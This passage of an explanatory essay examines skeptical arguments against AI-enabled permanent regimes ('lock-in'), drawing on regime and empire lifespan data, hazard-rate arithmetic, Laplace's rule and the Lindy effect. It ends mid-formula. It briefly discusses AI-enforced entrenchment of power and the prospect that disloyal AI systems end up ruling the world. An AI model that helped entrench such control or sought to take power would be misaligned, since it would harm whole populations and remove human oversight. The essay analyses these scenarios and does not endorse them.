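# Skeptical arguments that no regime can be made permanently stable

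## What it would mean for a regime to be permanently stable

In debates about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, a permanently stable regime is one that could hold power for millions of years, or until something beyond its control, such as running out of usable energy, ended it. No government has come close. Some researchers still take the idea seriously because advanced AI might remove weaknesses that have brought down governments, such as rulers dying, soldiers changing sides, and children growing up to disagree with their parents. Skeptics answer that some of these weaknesses would remain, or that new ones would replace them.

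Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the case at length in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023); Forethought is a research organisation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Given AGI, they make three claims:

- Computers could store a detailed specification of almost any set of values, even a whole mind to consult about new cases, without losing any of it.
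- Institutions run by AI systems could pursue those values competently and faithfully until an outside force stopped them, or until the values themselves called for a stop.
- If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions.

Together these amount to the permanence thesis, the claim that advanced AI makes it feasible to keep a regime, or the values it enforces, in place for millions of years or until an outside force stops it.

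The three authors say that storing values and fending off disruption both "seem solid", but they are less certain that AI systems would share an institution's goals to begin with and keep them while learning about a changing world. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they grant that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for a few million years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by stagnating. If it gave up growth and new technology, its AI systems would meet few situations that might change their aims. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and some luck with physics and alien civilisations. Setting aliens aside, they still think a society that stable is more likely possible than not.

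Finnveden and colleagues address whether such an institution is feasible. They say little about whether anyone would want to build one, and they do not predict that anyone will. They also expect that if nobody can make AI systems reliably loyal, disloyal AI systems will end up ruling the world. A skeptic who relies on that failure therefore cannot conclude that human history would continue as before.

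The philosopher William MacAskill defends a related view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks the persistence of values, including values that specify how they should themselves be revised, matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI, MacAskill writes, the system of government might then change dramatically, but the long-run future could still differ depending on which country had won. This version of the thesis could be true even if every particular regime eventually fell. It is also bolder, since MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects of this kind.

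Both works use the term lock-in for an event after which some important feature of the long-run future becomes far more predictable than it was before. The term covers more than permanent rule, since human extinction would also count. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by how hard a feature is to change, but that definition doesn't work well for the central case of a ruler who could change course on any day of the next million years but never does.

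### Regimes, rulers and values

A state is the lasting organisation that governs a territory. A regime is the group that rules a society, together with the rules by which it holds and passes on power. A state can outlive many regimes. A ruler is whoever is at the top at a given moment. Ideology is the doctrine a regime uses to justify itself. Values are what the people or machines in charge actually aim at, which may differ from the doctrine.

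A regime can outlast its rulers. The Chinese Communist Party has governed the People's Republic since 1949, through several changes of ruler. Political scientists do not treat such handovers as the end of a regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) gives China's routine replacement of presidents and prime ministers as an example of new leaders under an old regime.

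The doctrine has changed much more. Mao Zedong subordinated economic policy to class struggle. Mao's successors put modernisation first, and it began to shape the political process, according to Country Studies' *Marxism-Leninism-Mao Zedong Thought Re-thought*. The Chinese Communist Party's *Resolution on certain questions in the history of our party* (1981) credited Mao's thought with the revolution and criticised the excesses of the Cultural Revolution, the mass political campaign Mao had started. Under Xi Jinping, Maoist themes have returned. Chiu, Kardon and Kelly (2025) judge that the Party is now synonymous with Xi personally. They call this a fundamental change, even though the Party's sense of its place in history and its old insecurities have continued.

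Whether the Chinese regime has been stable depends on what was meant to last. Someone who cares which organisation holds power would say it has been stable for more than seventy-five years, but someone who wanted a country run on class struggle would say that cause was lost soon after Mao died, even though the Party stayed in office.

Even under an agreed definition, whether a regime has survived depends on how large a change in the rules must be to count as ending it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), treat the shahs' rule in Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime. Djuve and colleagues divide the same period into three regimes, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the CIA-backed coup of 1953. In their view, the coup replaced a government whose elected prime minister had real power with a personal monarchy. For the countries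 and years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes.

Both sides can choose a definition of regime change that favors their conclusion. A skeptic can make permanence look hopeless by counting every extension of the vote as the end of a regime (Djuve and colleagues do count the change from male to universal suffrage), while a defender can make it look easy by counting only revolutions. To argue fairly, each side has to specify in advance which feature of the regime is supposed to last.

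### When one autocracy follows another

Iran also shows that autocracy can survive the fall of an autocratic regime. The revolution of 1979 destroyed the monarchy, and its leaders arrested most of those who had held powerful positions under the shah, but the clerics who then ruled formed another autocracy. Geddes and colleagues find that more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down between 1946 and 2010 gave way to a new autocracy. They also find that the removal of a dictator led to democracy less than a quarter of the time, since in many cases the regime continued under someone else.

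The median autocratic regime in their data lasted 14 years. The median unbroken run of autocracy, which may contain several regimes, lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset. History is therefore much stronger evidence that a given dictatorship will fall than that its country will stop being a dictatorship.

A long series of tyrannies, each with its own aims, would be a disaster for the people living under them, but it would refute one version of the permanence thesis, the claim that one institution can pursue one set of values for millions of years. A succession of tyrants would count less against MacAskill's position if they happened to share the values that mattered.

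### Possibility, duration and likelihood

A skeptic may deny that permanent stability is possible, that it would last anything like millions of years, or that it is likely to come about. These denials need different evidence.

The hardest skeptical position to defend is that a permanently stable regime is impossible. Finnveden and colleagues allow their imagined institution to be very rich, very cautious and stagnant to any degree, so the skeptic has to find an obstacle that no amount of money or preparation would remove. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) offers one candidate. It argues that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because autonomous systems will develop in ways that no regime can align with its values or punish. The permanence thesis fails if this holds for every AI system anyone could ever build. But it may hold only for the systems that governments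 will build in a hurry, under competitive pressure, in which case it shows that a lasting regime is less likely without showing that one is impossible.

AI might greatly prolong a dictatorship and still leave it far short of permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Someone could accept that estimate and still find it absurd to suggest that such a government could last a million years.

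The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has published a rough calculation that puts the chance of "stable totalitarianism" over about the next century below 1 percent. The organisation considers such a regime possible, and thinks there is a significant chance that powerful AI will give someone the technical means to create one. But it gives a dictator who tries only a 5 percent chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Since the low estimate partly depends on that resistance, it is not a reason to leave resisting to others. The estimate also doesn't contradict Finnveden and colleagues, who made no forecast.

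### The arithmetic of lasting a million years

The hazard rate is the chance that a regime ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If a hundred regimes are in place in January and two fall by December, the hazard rate for that year is 2 percent. Djuve and colleagues find that the rate was between 1 and 5 percent each year from 1880 to the First World War, but about 20 percent in the revolutionary year of 1848.

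Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of surviving the whole period is then

S = e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The exponential appears because survival is a matter of repeated multiplication. A regime with a 2 percent hazard has a 98 percent chance of getting through one year, 98 percent of 98 percent for two years, and so on, and over many years the product comes very close to this formula.

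In Geddes and colleagues' data, monarchies are the most durable autocracies, and about 2 percent of them fail each year. At that rate, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.7 after 35 years, which leaves a roughly even chance of survival. After a thousand years it reaches 20, and the chance of survival is about two in a billion.

For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, S must be one half, so H must be the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. That is an average hazard of about 7 in 10 million a year, nearly 30,000 times lower than the monarchies' rate. Even a regime with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, far below the monarchies' rate, would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years but practically no chance of lasting a million.

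Natural disasters show how strict this standard is. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that such disasters carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century of ending humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. That is roughly one in a million a year. If it stayed constant, this risk alone would cut the chance of getting through a million years to 37 percent, before counting any coup, war or change of heart. They argue that an AI civilisation would not share this risk. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight for some years, and machines running on nuclear power or stored energy could keep going until it returned. The reply is reasonable, but it means the thesis requires a regime safer from natural catastrophe than the human species has been.

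A regime can start with a substantial hazard and still have a good chance of lasting forever if the hazard falls fast enough to keep the cumulative total small. For example, if the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and halves every decade, the total never rises above about 0.29, and the regime has a 75 percent chance of never ending. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for rulers who use each period of security to win a longer one. But if some part of the hazard has a floor, even one in a million a year, the total grows without limit and the regime almost certainly ends at some point. Much of the disagreement between skeptics and defenders is about whether such a floor exists and how low it is.

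An even chance of lasting a million years can also reflect ignorance. Finnveden and colleagues measure stability by the odds that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations. Someone without that knowledge might think an AI-run regime equally likely to collapse within a few centuries or to last more or less for ever. They would then give it an even chance of reaching a million years without believing that its hazard was ever 7 in 10 million a year. A skeptic therefore needs to do more than object that nobody could measure so small a rate.

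The same calculation shows why autocracy tends to last longer than any single autocratic regime. A median regime lifespan of 14 years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 5 percent a year. If half of all breakdowns lead to another autocracy, autocracy ends at half that rate and its median duration doubles to 28 years, which matches the higher of the two figures in Geddes and colleagues' comparison.

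Finnveden and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the chance that lock-in ever happens. If the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to enter one eventually. At 1 in 1,000 a year, for instance, the probability that it has done so passes one half after about 700 years. This conclusion assumes that the yearly chance doesn't dwindle and that the world can't leave a stable state once it has entered one.

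## How long states and regimes have lasted

Most estimates of how long governments last come from lists of empires that have ended. A historian or political scientist compiles the dates, and a statistician can then use the spread of lifespans to work out whether the hazard rate, the chance that a surviving empire would end in a given year, changed with age.

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) examined the lifespans of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They averaged about 220 years and roughly followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant risk of collapse produces. Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* explained that such a distribution is "memoryless", meaning that an empire's age does not help predict whether it will fall soon.

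A mean lifespan of 220 years implies a hazard of 1 in 220, or about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of reaching 1,000 years is e^(−1000/220), or about 1 percent. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazard would have to be about 6,600 times lower. Only one of Arbesman's 41 empires, Elam in what is now south-western Iran, reached 1,000 years.

Arbesman took the durations from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who had measured the areas of empires on historical maps. In *Size and duration of empires: growth-decline curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.*, Taagepera (1978) measured an empire's duration from when it first reached 80 percent of its stable maximum size to when it had shrunk to 50 percent. By this measure the Byzantine Empire lasted 350 years from 395, ending seven centuries before the Ottomans captured Constantinople in 1453. The 220-year figure is therefore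 the time that an average empire spent near its full size. A ruling group could stay in power after losing half its land, or lose power without any change in the borders.

Some of the entries are also doubtful. Taagepera suspected that Elam looked so durable because historians know little about its breakdowns. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a blog post on ancient history, criticizes later researchers for reusing the lists without checking whether every empire still belonged on them.

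Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, retested Arbesman's result on 168 empires from the last five thousand years, using start and end dates instead of territory. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210. An exponential distribution with that mean has a median of 207, so the fit is close, and a standard statistical test found no significant departure from it. (Ciliberti points out that passing such a test does not prove the distribution is exponential.)

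The curve fits the very oldest empires less well. With a mean of 298 years, about six of the 168 empires should have lasted 1,000 years, and Ciliberti names five that did. But the curve gives only a 20 percent chance that even one would last 2,000 years, and the database has two of about that age, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India. A few very old states may have become safer with time, or historians may have joined several separate states under one name. The second explanation seems likely for the Pandyas, who spent long periods under their neighbours' rule.

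Ciliberti also tracked each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically ended at or near their largest size, with no visible decline. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) fits a smooth curve of rise and decline to 14 empires, but only after removing some sudden losses as probable quirks of record-keeping. One of these was Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, which was real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822. The curve is therefore weak evidence that empires fade gradually.

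Better transport and communications let empires grow much larger over five thousand years, but empires did not last any longer. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, found that large states spent a median of 130 years above half their peak size, and that this did not change over the whole period. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter in a 2024 book, gives 180 years for the very largest empires and 100 years when smaller but still major states are included, and also finds no increase over time.

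### Whether states become more fragile with age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, disagree with Arbesman about whether a state's age affects its risk of ending. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to 324 premodern states in MOROS (Mortality of States), a database they built, and 291 in Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both, the risk rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off.

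Luke Kemp, one of the team, dates the 324 states to 2000 BC to AD 1800 in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Washington State University's press release, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, gives the period as five millennia, which is closer to the span of the whole MOROS database.

A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100. The risk that a state will end also rises at first, but then it levels off, which one research team thinks is why a few states have lasted for millennia. The team still found the early rise when it left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or quarrel over the succession. It suggests that states lose resilience as problems such as inequality and environmental damage build up.

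Another possible explanation for the early rise is that historians have missed many of the states that died young. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also have classed it as an uprising or an interlude, as they might the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. Because Seshat's compilers mostly sampled at hundred-year intervals, they could also have missed a brief state that existed only between two samples.

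Wand modelled this by multiplying two curves. The first is survival under a constant hazard, e^(−at). The second is the chance that a state which lasted t years gets into the database, 1 − e^(−bt), which rises from zero toward one as t increases. If a is 0.005 and b is 0.01, about 0.5 percent of states end each year, whatever their age. The chance of entering the database is about 10 percent for a state that lasts ten years and 63 percent for one that lasts a century. The most common lifespan in the database would be about 110 years, and young states would seem less likely to end than old ones, although the risk was the same at every age.

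Wand's model fitted the MOROS data about as well as Scheffer and colleagues' model did, and the Seshat data slightly worse. Wand offered it as a warning about historical data and did not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues.

Modern records should miss fewer short-lived regimes. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that in some countries the risk of a change of system was high at first, then low and steady, then high again. This slightly supports Wand's suspicion, although new states emerging from colonial rule may have faced dangers that ancient states did not.

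The disagreement is about a state's first two centuries. For older states, Arbesman, Ciliberti, Wand, and Scheffer and colleagues all use a roughly constant hazard, and none found that states in general became safer as they aged.

### Rulers, regimes and constitutions

Individual rulers last a much shorter time than states. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that half ended within ten years. The chance that a reign would end in any given year was about 7 percent, no matter how long the emperor had already ruled. Age at accession made no difference to how long the reign lasted.

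That is surprising, because the risk of natural death rises with age. Emperors also faced other risks, at least in Rome. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 rulers died violently.

In China, the lifespan depends on whether one counts reigns, dynasties or the imperial system. Half the reigns ended within ten years. Dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, according to Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors. Rule by emperors lasted more than 2,100 years, with interruptions.

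Geddes and colleagues found that modern autocratic regimes lasted a median of 14 years. That is not much longer than the emperors' ten years, even though a regime can include several rulers. Their sample covers 110 countries with more than a million people, so it leaves out small countries.

Sheikh Hasina's increasingly repressive government in Bangladesh had been in power for fifteen years, close to that median, when protests forced her to flee in August 2024. The Assad family ruled Syria for 54 years. Hafez al-Assad seized power in 1970, and his son Bashar took over in 2000. Bashar fled to Russia in December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels began an offensive in the north-west. At a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, about 7 percent of autocratic regimes would last as long as the Assads did.

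Written constitutions are also short-lived. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) puts the median lifespan of national constitutions since 1789 at about 19 years. But a regime can outlast its constitution. The People's Republic of China adopted four constitutions between 1954 and 1982, all under the Communist Party. The reverse happened in Germany, where the Nazis destroyed the Weimar Republic but never formally repealed its constitution.

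The table converts these durations into hazards, assuming each hazard was constant. The last column shows how many times lower each hazard would have to be for a state or regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

| What ended | Researchers | Duration | Hazard per year | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reigns of Chinese emperors | Haywood and colleagues | Half-life 10 years | 6.9% | 100,000 times |
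| Autocratic regimes, 1946–2010 | Geddes and colleagues | Median 14 years | 5.0% | 71,000 times |
| National constitutions since 1789 | Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton | Median 19 years | 3.6% | 53,000 times |
| 41 ancient empires | Arbesman | Mean 220 years | 0.45% | 6,600 times |
| 168 empires | Ciliberti | Mean 298 years | 0.34% | 4,800 times |

The figure for autocratic regimes is the closest match for the permanence thesis. The empire figures favor the thesis more because they are at least ten times longer, but this is partly because an empire can outlive several regimes.

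### What counts as an ending

The databases count very different events as the end of a state. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an entry may end with the collapse of a whole society, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp hopes later versions will separate real collapses from mere changes of elite.

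Even when historians agree on what happened, they may disagree about when a state or regime began or ended. Kemp gives three candidates for the end of the Byzantine Empire: its great loss of territory to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century, the crusaders' sack of Constantinople in 1204 and the fall of the city in 1453. The MOROS team used both early and late estimates for such cases. The Assads' 54 years become 61 if the Syrian regime began with the Ba'ath Party's coup of 1963.

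Compilers also have to decide when to count two states as one. Ciliberti's database counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Taagepera's 1997 study generally counts successive regimes on the same territory as one state. On that basis, only two existing states, China since the Manchu conquest and Russia since its beginnings as Muscovy, had spent more than two centuries above half their maximum size. The revolutions of 1911 and 1949 in China and of 1917 in Russia aren't counted as endings, although each destroyed a regime. A skeptic who quotes an average lifespan of two or three centuries therefore leaves out many of the endings most directly relevant to whether a regime can be made permanent.

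The choice of cases matters most for the longest lifespans. Kemp left out 30 candidates, including Elam, Venice and the Papal States, because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. Elam and Venice are among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires. Whether any state has lasted 2,000 years thus depends on a few cases that specialists dispute.

### Regimes that are still alive

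Suppose that five of ten regimes fell after ten years each, and the other five are still in power after forty. The fallen regimes lasted ten years on average, which suggests a hazard of 10 percent a year. But the ten regimes have been in power for a combined 250 years, with only five endings, so 2 percent is a better estimate. Leaving out the surviving regimes makes the hazard look five times higher. Treating them as if they had ended today would also mislead, because it would give an average lifespan of 25 years instead of the 50 implied by a 2 percent hazard.

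Survival analysis avoids both mistakes by treating an existing regime's current age as the minimum time it will last. Researchers can also study only states whose end dates are known. Scheffer and colleagues used premodern states for this reason, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

A sample of states that have ended can show how long they lasted, but it cannot show that all states end, because it leaves out any state that hasn't. Adding today's regimes would so far give little support to the claim that a regime can be permanent, since hardly any of them is more than three centuries old.

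### Institutions that have lasted a thousand years

Some institutions have lasted much longer than any modern regime. The papacy is probably the best example for someone who thinks a governing body can be made to last. Popes have led the Roman church for well over 1,500 years, and they still appoint bishops and settle doctrine for more than a billion Catholics. But the rules of succession have changed, and cardinals gained the leading role in electing popes only in 1059. Popes also used to rule much of central Italy, but they had lost that territory to the new Italian state by 1870 and now govern less than half a square kilometre. The papacy has kept its organisation and its authority over believers but lost most of its power to compel anyone.

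In Japan the same family has held the throne since at least the sixth century, but for most of the years between 1192 and 1867 military rulers called shoguns governed in the emperor's name. The constitution of 1947 left the emperor with no powers of government. The weakness of the office may have helped the family and the title last, because a shogun had little to gain by abolishing it.

Universities have kept their names and much of their organisation. The University of Bologna traditionally dates its founding to 1088 and has since operated under a medieval commune, the popes, Napoleon, a monarchy, fascism and a republic. It could outlast governments partly because it did not compete with them for power.

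Very old firms are weak evidence of unusual durability, because people have founded so many firms that some would last by chance. *The mortality of companies* reviews earlier research which found that company lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution. If firms failed at a constant 1 percent a year, about 1 in 22,000 would last 1,000 years, so a million firms would leave about 45 survivors even though all had faced the same risk. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, traces its history to 578. It ran into debt and became a subsidiary of a larger construction company in 2006, so the name and the craft continued after the family had lost control.

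The Hudson's Bay Company was for a time both a firm and a government. An English royal charter of 1670 gave it a vast territory in what is now Canada, which it ruled for two centuries before surrendering it in 1870. It carried on as a retailer until 2025, when it went bankrupt, closed its last shops and sold its name to Canadian Tire, another retailer.

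## The argument from past endings and the Lindy effect

The simplest reason for doubting that a regime could be permanent is that so many regimes have fallen. In steps, the argument is:

1. All sufficiently old regimes have ended.
2. A future regime that relied on advanced AI would resemble them in the ways that affect survival.
3. That regime will therefore end as well.

The opening premise needs correcting. The words "sufficiently old" exclude regimes still in power, but a skeptic can make the premise true of any collection of regimes by setting the cutoff before the oldest surviving regime was founded. A fairer version is that nearly all regimes founded more than three centuries ago have ended, and that most of those in power today are too young to be evidence either way. This supports a weaker conclusion, that a new regime of the same kind would probably fall within a few centuries. That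 conclusion still counts against the permanence thesis, which requires a regime to last thousands of times longer.

No regime could have lasted a million years, because states have existed for only about five thousand. History is evidence about the thesis only if future regimes would face hazards similar to those past regimes faced.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, discusses a question from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: how confident should anyone be that an unbroken pattern will continue? Laplace imagined drawing balls at random from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls, putting each ball back before the next draw. If every proportion of black balls seemed equally likely at the start, and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). That chance shrinks as the run gets longer but never reaches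 zero.

Ciliberti's database has 168 empires with known end dates. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next empire never falls would be 1 in 170. This is probably too low, because an empire that still existed would have no end date and so would not be among the 168.

The urn also has to stay the same. If someone swaps it after the 168th draw, the earlier draws are no evidence about the next ball, however many there were. Laplace's rule gives the weight of a long run of similar cases, assuming the next case is similar too. It can't show that an AI-run regime would resemble earlier regimes, which defenders of the permanence thesis deny.

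### Four old causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have been unstable in the past, and argue that AI could remove each of them.

Foreign intervention has ended some regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a government without invading. Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because it would have no outsiders. Nobody has formed one, but Finnveden and colleagues think this is weak evidence about the future, since the necessary technology is recent.

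Rulers also age and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems don't age, and a regime could store copies of them in many places, so that no accident or assassination would destroy them all.

New technology and new ways of organising society can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, where hierarchies worked better than the more equal arrangements that came before, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. A civilisation that had already invented everything important would face no more such upheavals. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could be safe from them much sooner. If it already dominated the world and could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked, an invention would be unlikely to help a powerless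 faction enough to overtake it.

The remaining cause is rebellion. Sometimes a government's own soldiers and police turn on it or stand aside, and sometimes rebels win even though those forces stay loyal. Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and police, and a large enough advantage in force would let the government defeat any other rebels.

Finnveden and colleagues reply by pointing to differences in the causes of collapse. This is a better reply than saying that AI is new, since every regime is new in some respect. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people for centuries, but those deaths are no guide to how many it will kill next year, because vaccination eradicated the disease. A record of regimes that fell to coups and invasions would be just as poor a guide to the future of a regime immune to both.

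However, removing a single cause may achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably, most dictators who were spared by this would soon fall to something else. The reply therefore depends on AI dealing with all the main causes.

### The roulette wheel

MacAskill considers a broader version of the skeptical argument, which holds that civilisation has always been in flux and almost nothing has had lasting effects, so people should expect the flux to continue. He answers that past flux doesn't rule out eventual stability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel is spinning but always settles in a single slot.

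The roulette comparison shows that past flux doesn't guarantee future flux, but it gives no reason by itself to think that history will settle. People know that a roulette ball will stop because friction slows it and the wheel has slots to catch it, so MacAskill needs something in history that slows change as friction slows the ball.

He expects technology to lift two limits on powerful people. They have had little control over the distant future, because they die, can't choose the values of the next generation and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. They have also kept running into surprises, such as floods, epidemics, rebellions, inventions, foreign enemies and their own mistakes. Advanced AI could help with prediction and planning, and the supply of disruptive inventions would eventually run out.

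Foreign enemies are harder to deal with. MacAskill suggests that even if no single power dominated the world, the balance between several powers could become permanent, provided that defending territory was much easier than attacking it. But he acknowledges that earlier periods of this kind were temporary. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until someone found better ways to attack. He thinks the next such period might last, particularly if people settle other star systems that prove very hard to conquer. The skeptic's induction still has some force here, because every defensive advantage so far has eventually disappeared and nobody can yet test the claim about star systems.

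### Causes that nobody has listed

Finnveden and colleagues say that their four causes aren't meant to be exhaustive. Scheffer and colleagues suspect that inequality and environmental damage build up as states age, and neither fits neatly under any of the four. A healthy ruler's change of mind doesn't fit neatly either.

New technology can also create new causes of collapse. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about military threats to a dominant institution is cybersecurity. A hack that did limited damage in a world of many governments might cause worldwide problems if a single institution ran everything, so a regime that eliminated foreign enemies by absorbing them all would expose itself to this risk.

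The historical record is long enough to reveal causes of collapse that strike every few centuries, but much too short to reveal rarer ones. This limits the defenders' reply that a common cause of collapse would have shown up by now. Ciliberti's 168 empires add up to only about 50,000 years of rule. A cause with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending a regime each year would more likely than not have ended none of them. Yet a regime exposed to it for a million years would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving.

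This doesn't show that such causes exist. A skeptic who has never seen one can't claim to know its rate, and a regime that stopped inventing things would at least stop adding new ones. But the calculation does mean that AI could remove all four familiar causes and still leave the hazard far higher than the permanence thesis requires.

### Earlier predictions that tyranny would last

A skeptic can add that people have overestimated new methods of control before. James Burnham and Jeane Kirkpatrick are natural examples, but their claims were more guarded than this argument suggests.

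In *The Managerial Revolution*, the American political theorist Burnham (1941) argued that capitalism was giving way to a society ruled by managers, the people who direct production and run the state. He thought totalitarian government had become possible only with modern technology, above all rapid transport and communication, because earlier governments had lacked the physical means to coordinate so much of people's lives. This sounds like an early version of the argument about AI, but Burnham expected totalitarianism to be temporary. He compared the dictators of his day with sixteenth-century monarchs such as Henry VIII, whose harsh methods had gradually given way to democratic systems after capitalism was secure. He wrote that Stalin, Hitler and Mussolini would go, but the managers would remain as a class and would probably come to prefer some limited form of democracy. In a magazine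 condensation with the same title, *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he called totalitarianism "merely one political form" that a managerial society could take.

Burnham also doubted that anyone could keep control of the whole world. He thought that administering it would be too big a job for any human group, that no state could raise an army both large and cohesive enough to patrol it, and that its peoples were too different from one another. Even if a power seemed to have conquered the world, he expected its empire to fall apart soon. His argument may offer less support to skeptics today, because the difficulties with administrators and soldiers come from human limits that Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to overcome.

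George Orwell, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), found that those of Burnham's forecasts that could be checked had failed. Burnham had expected Germany to win the war, to leave the Soviet Union alone until Britain was beaten, and then to defeat it. By the winter of 1944–45 he was writing that the Soviet Union was close to conquering all of Eurasia. Orwell noticed that Burnham always predicted more of whatever was already happening, and attributed this to a worship of power that made whoever was winning look invincible.

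Orwell's diagnosis is a useful warning against extrapolating from the current strength of a government or a technology, but his own forecasts were mixed. He wrote that the Soviet regime would either democratise or perish, and it collapsed 45 years later. But he also called capitalism obviously doomed, and said that if he had to make a prophecy, it would be that continuing Soviet policy could lead only to atomic war. He thought an "everlasting slave empire" could not endure because slavery was no longer a stable basis for human society. That may have been true of the Soviet Union, but a regime whose machines did all the work might not need slaves.

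In the same essay, Orwell objected to the idea that a society of free and equal people is impossible because none has ever existed. He wrote that one could have proved in 1900, by the same argument, that aeroplanes were impossible. The objection applies equally to the claim that no regime can be permanent because none has been.

In *Dictatorships & Double Standards*, the American political scientist Kirkpatrick (1979) criticised President Carter for helping to bring down friendly autocrats in Iran and Nicaragua. She argued that right-wing autocracies sometimes became democracies but no communist society ever had, and that the century's history gave "no grounds for expecting" radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Ten years later, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

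Kirkpatrick had not said that communist rule would last forever. Her more specific forecasts were comparisons, and most of them did well. She thought liberalisation was much more likely in Brazil, Argentina and Chile than in Cuba, in Taiwan than in mainland China, and in South Korea than in North Korea. By the end of the century, all five countries she favoured were democracies, while communist parties still ruled the other three. She also thought Zaire had better chances than Angola, but neither became a stable democracy. Americas Quarterly's *Democracies and Double Standards* (2009) also summarised her thesis as a comparison, describing totalitarian regimes as more durable and traditional autocracies as more temporary.

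Her mistake is a problem for the skeptic, because she reasoned the same way. No communist regime had become a democracy in the six decades since the Russian Revolution, so she saw no grounds for expecting one to. That record stopped being a good guide once the conditions behind it changed, and defenders of the permanence thesis say that AI will change the conditions in which regimes have always fallen.

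The examples therefore help the skeptic less than they first seem to. Neither writer claimed that new technology had made tyranny permanent. A long list of people who did make that claim would still be hard to interpret, because events can refute a prediction of permanence but can never confirm it.

### How the Lindy effect works

Laplace's rule gives quite different results if each white ball stands for a year that one regime has survived. After ten years, the chance that the regime ends in the next year is 1 in 12. After a hundred years, it is 1 in 102. This is a version of the Lindy effect, in which the longer some things have lasted, the longer they can be expected to continue. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after Lindy's, a delicatessen in an anecdote about comedians' careers.

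In the form that matches Laplace's rule, something that has already lasted t₀ years has a chance of reaching a total age of t years equal to

S(t) = t₀ / t

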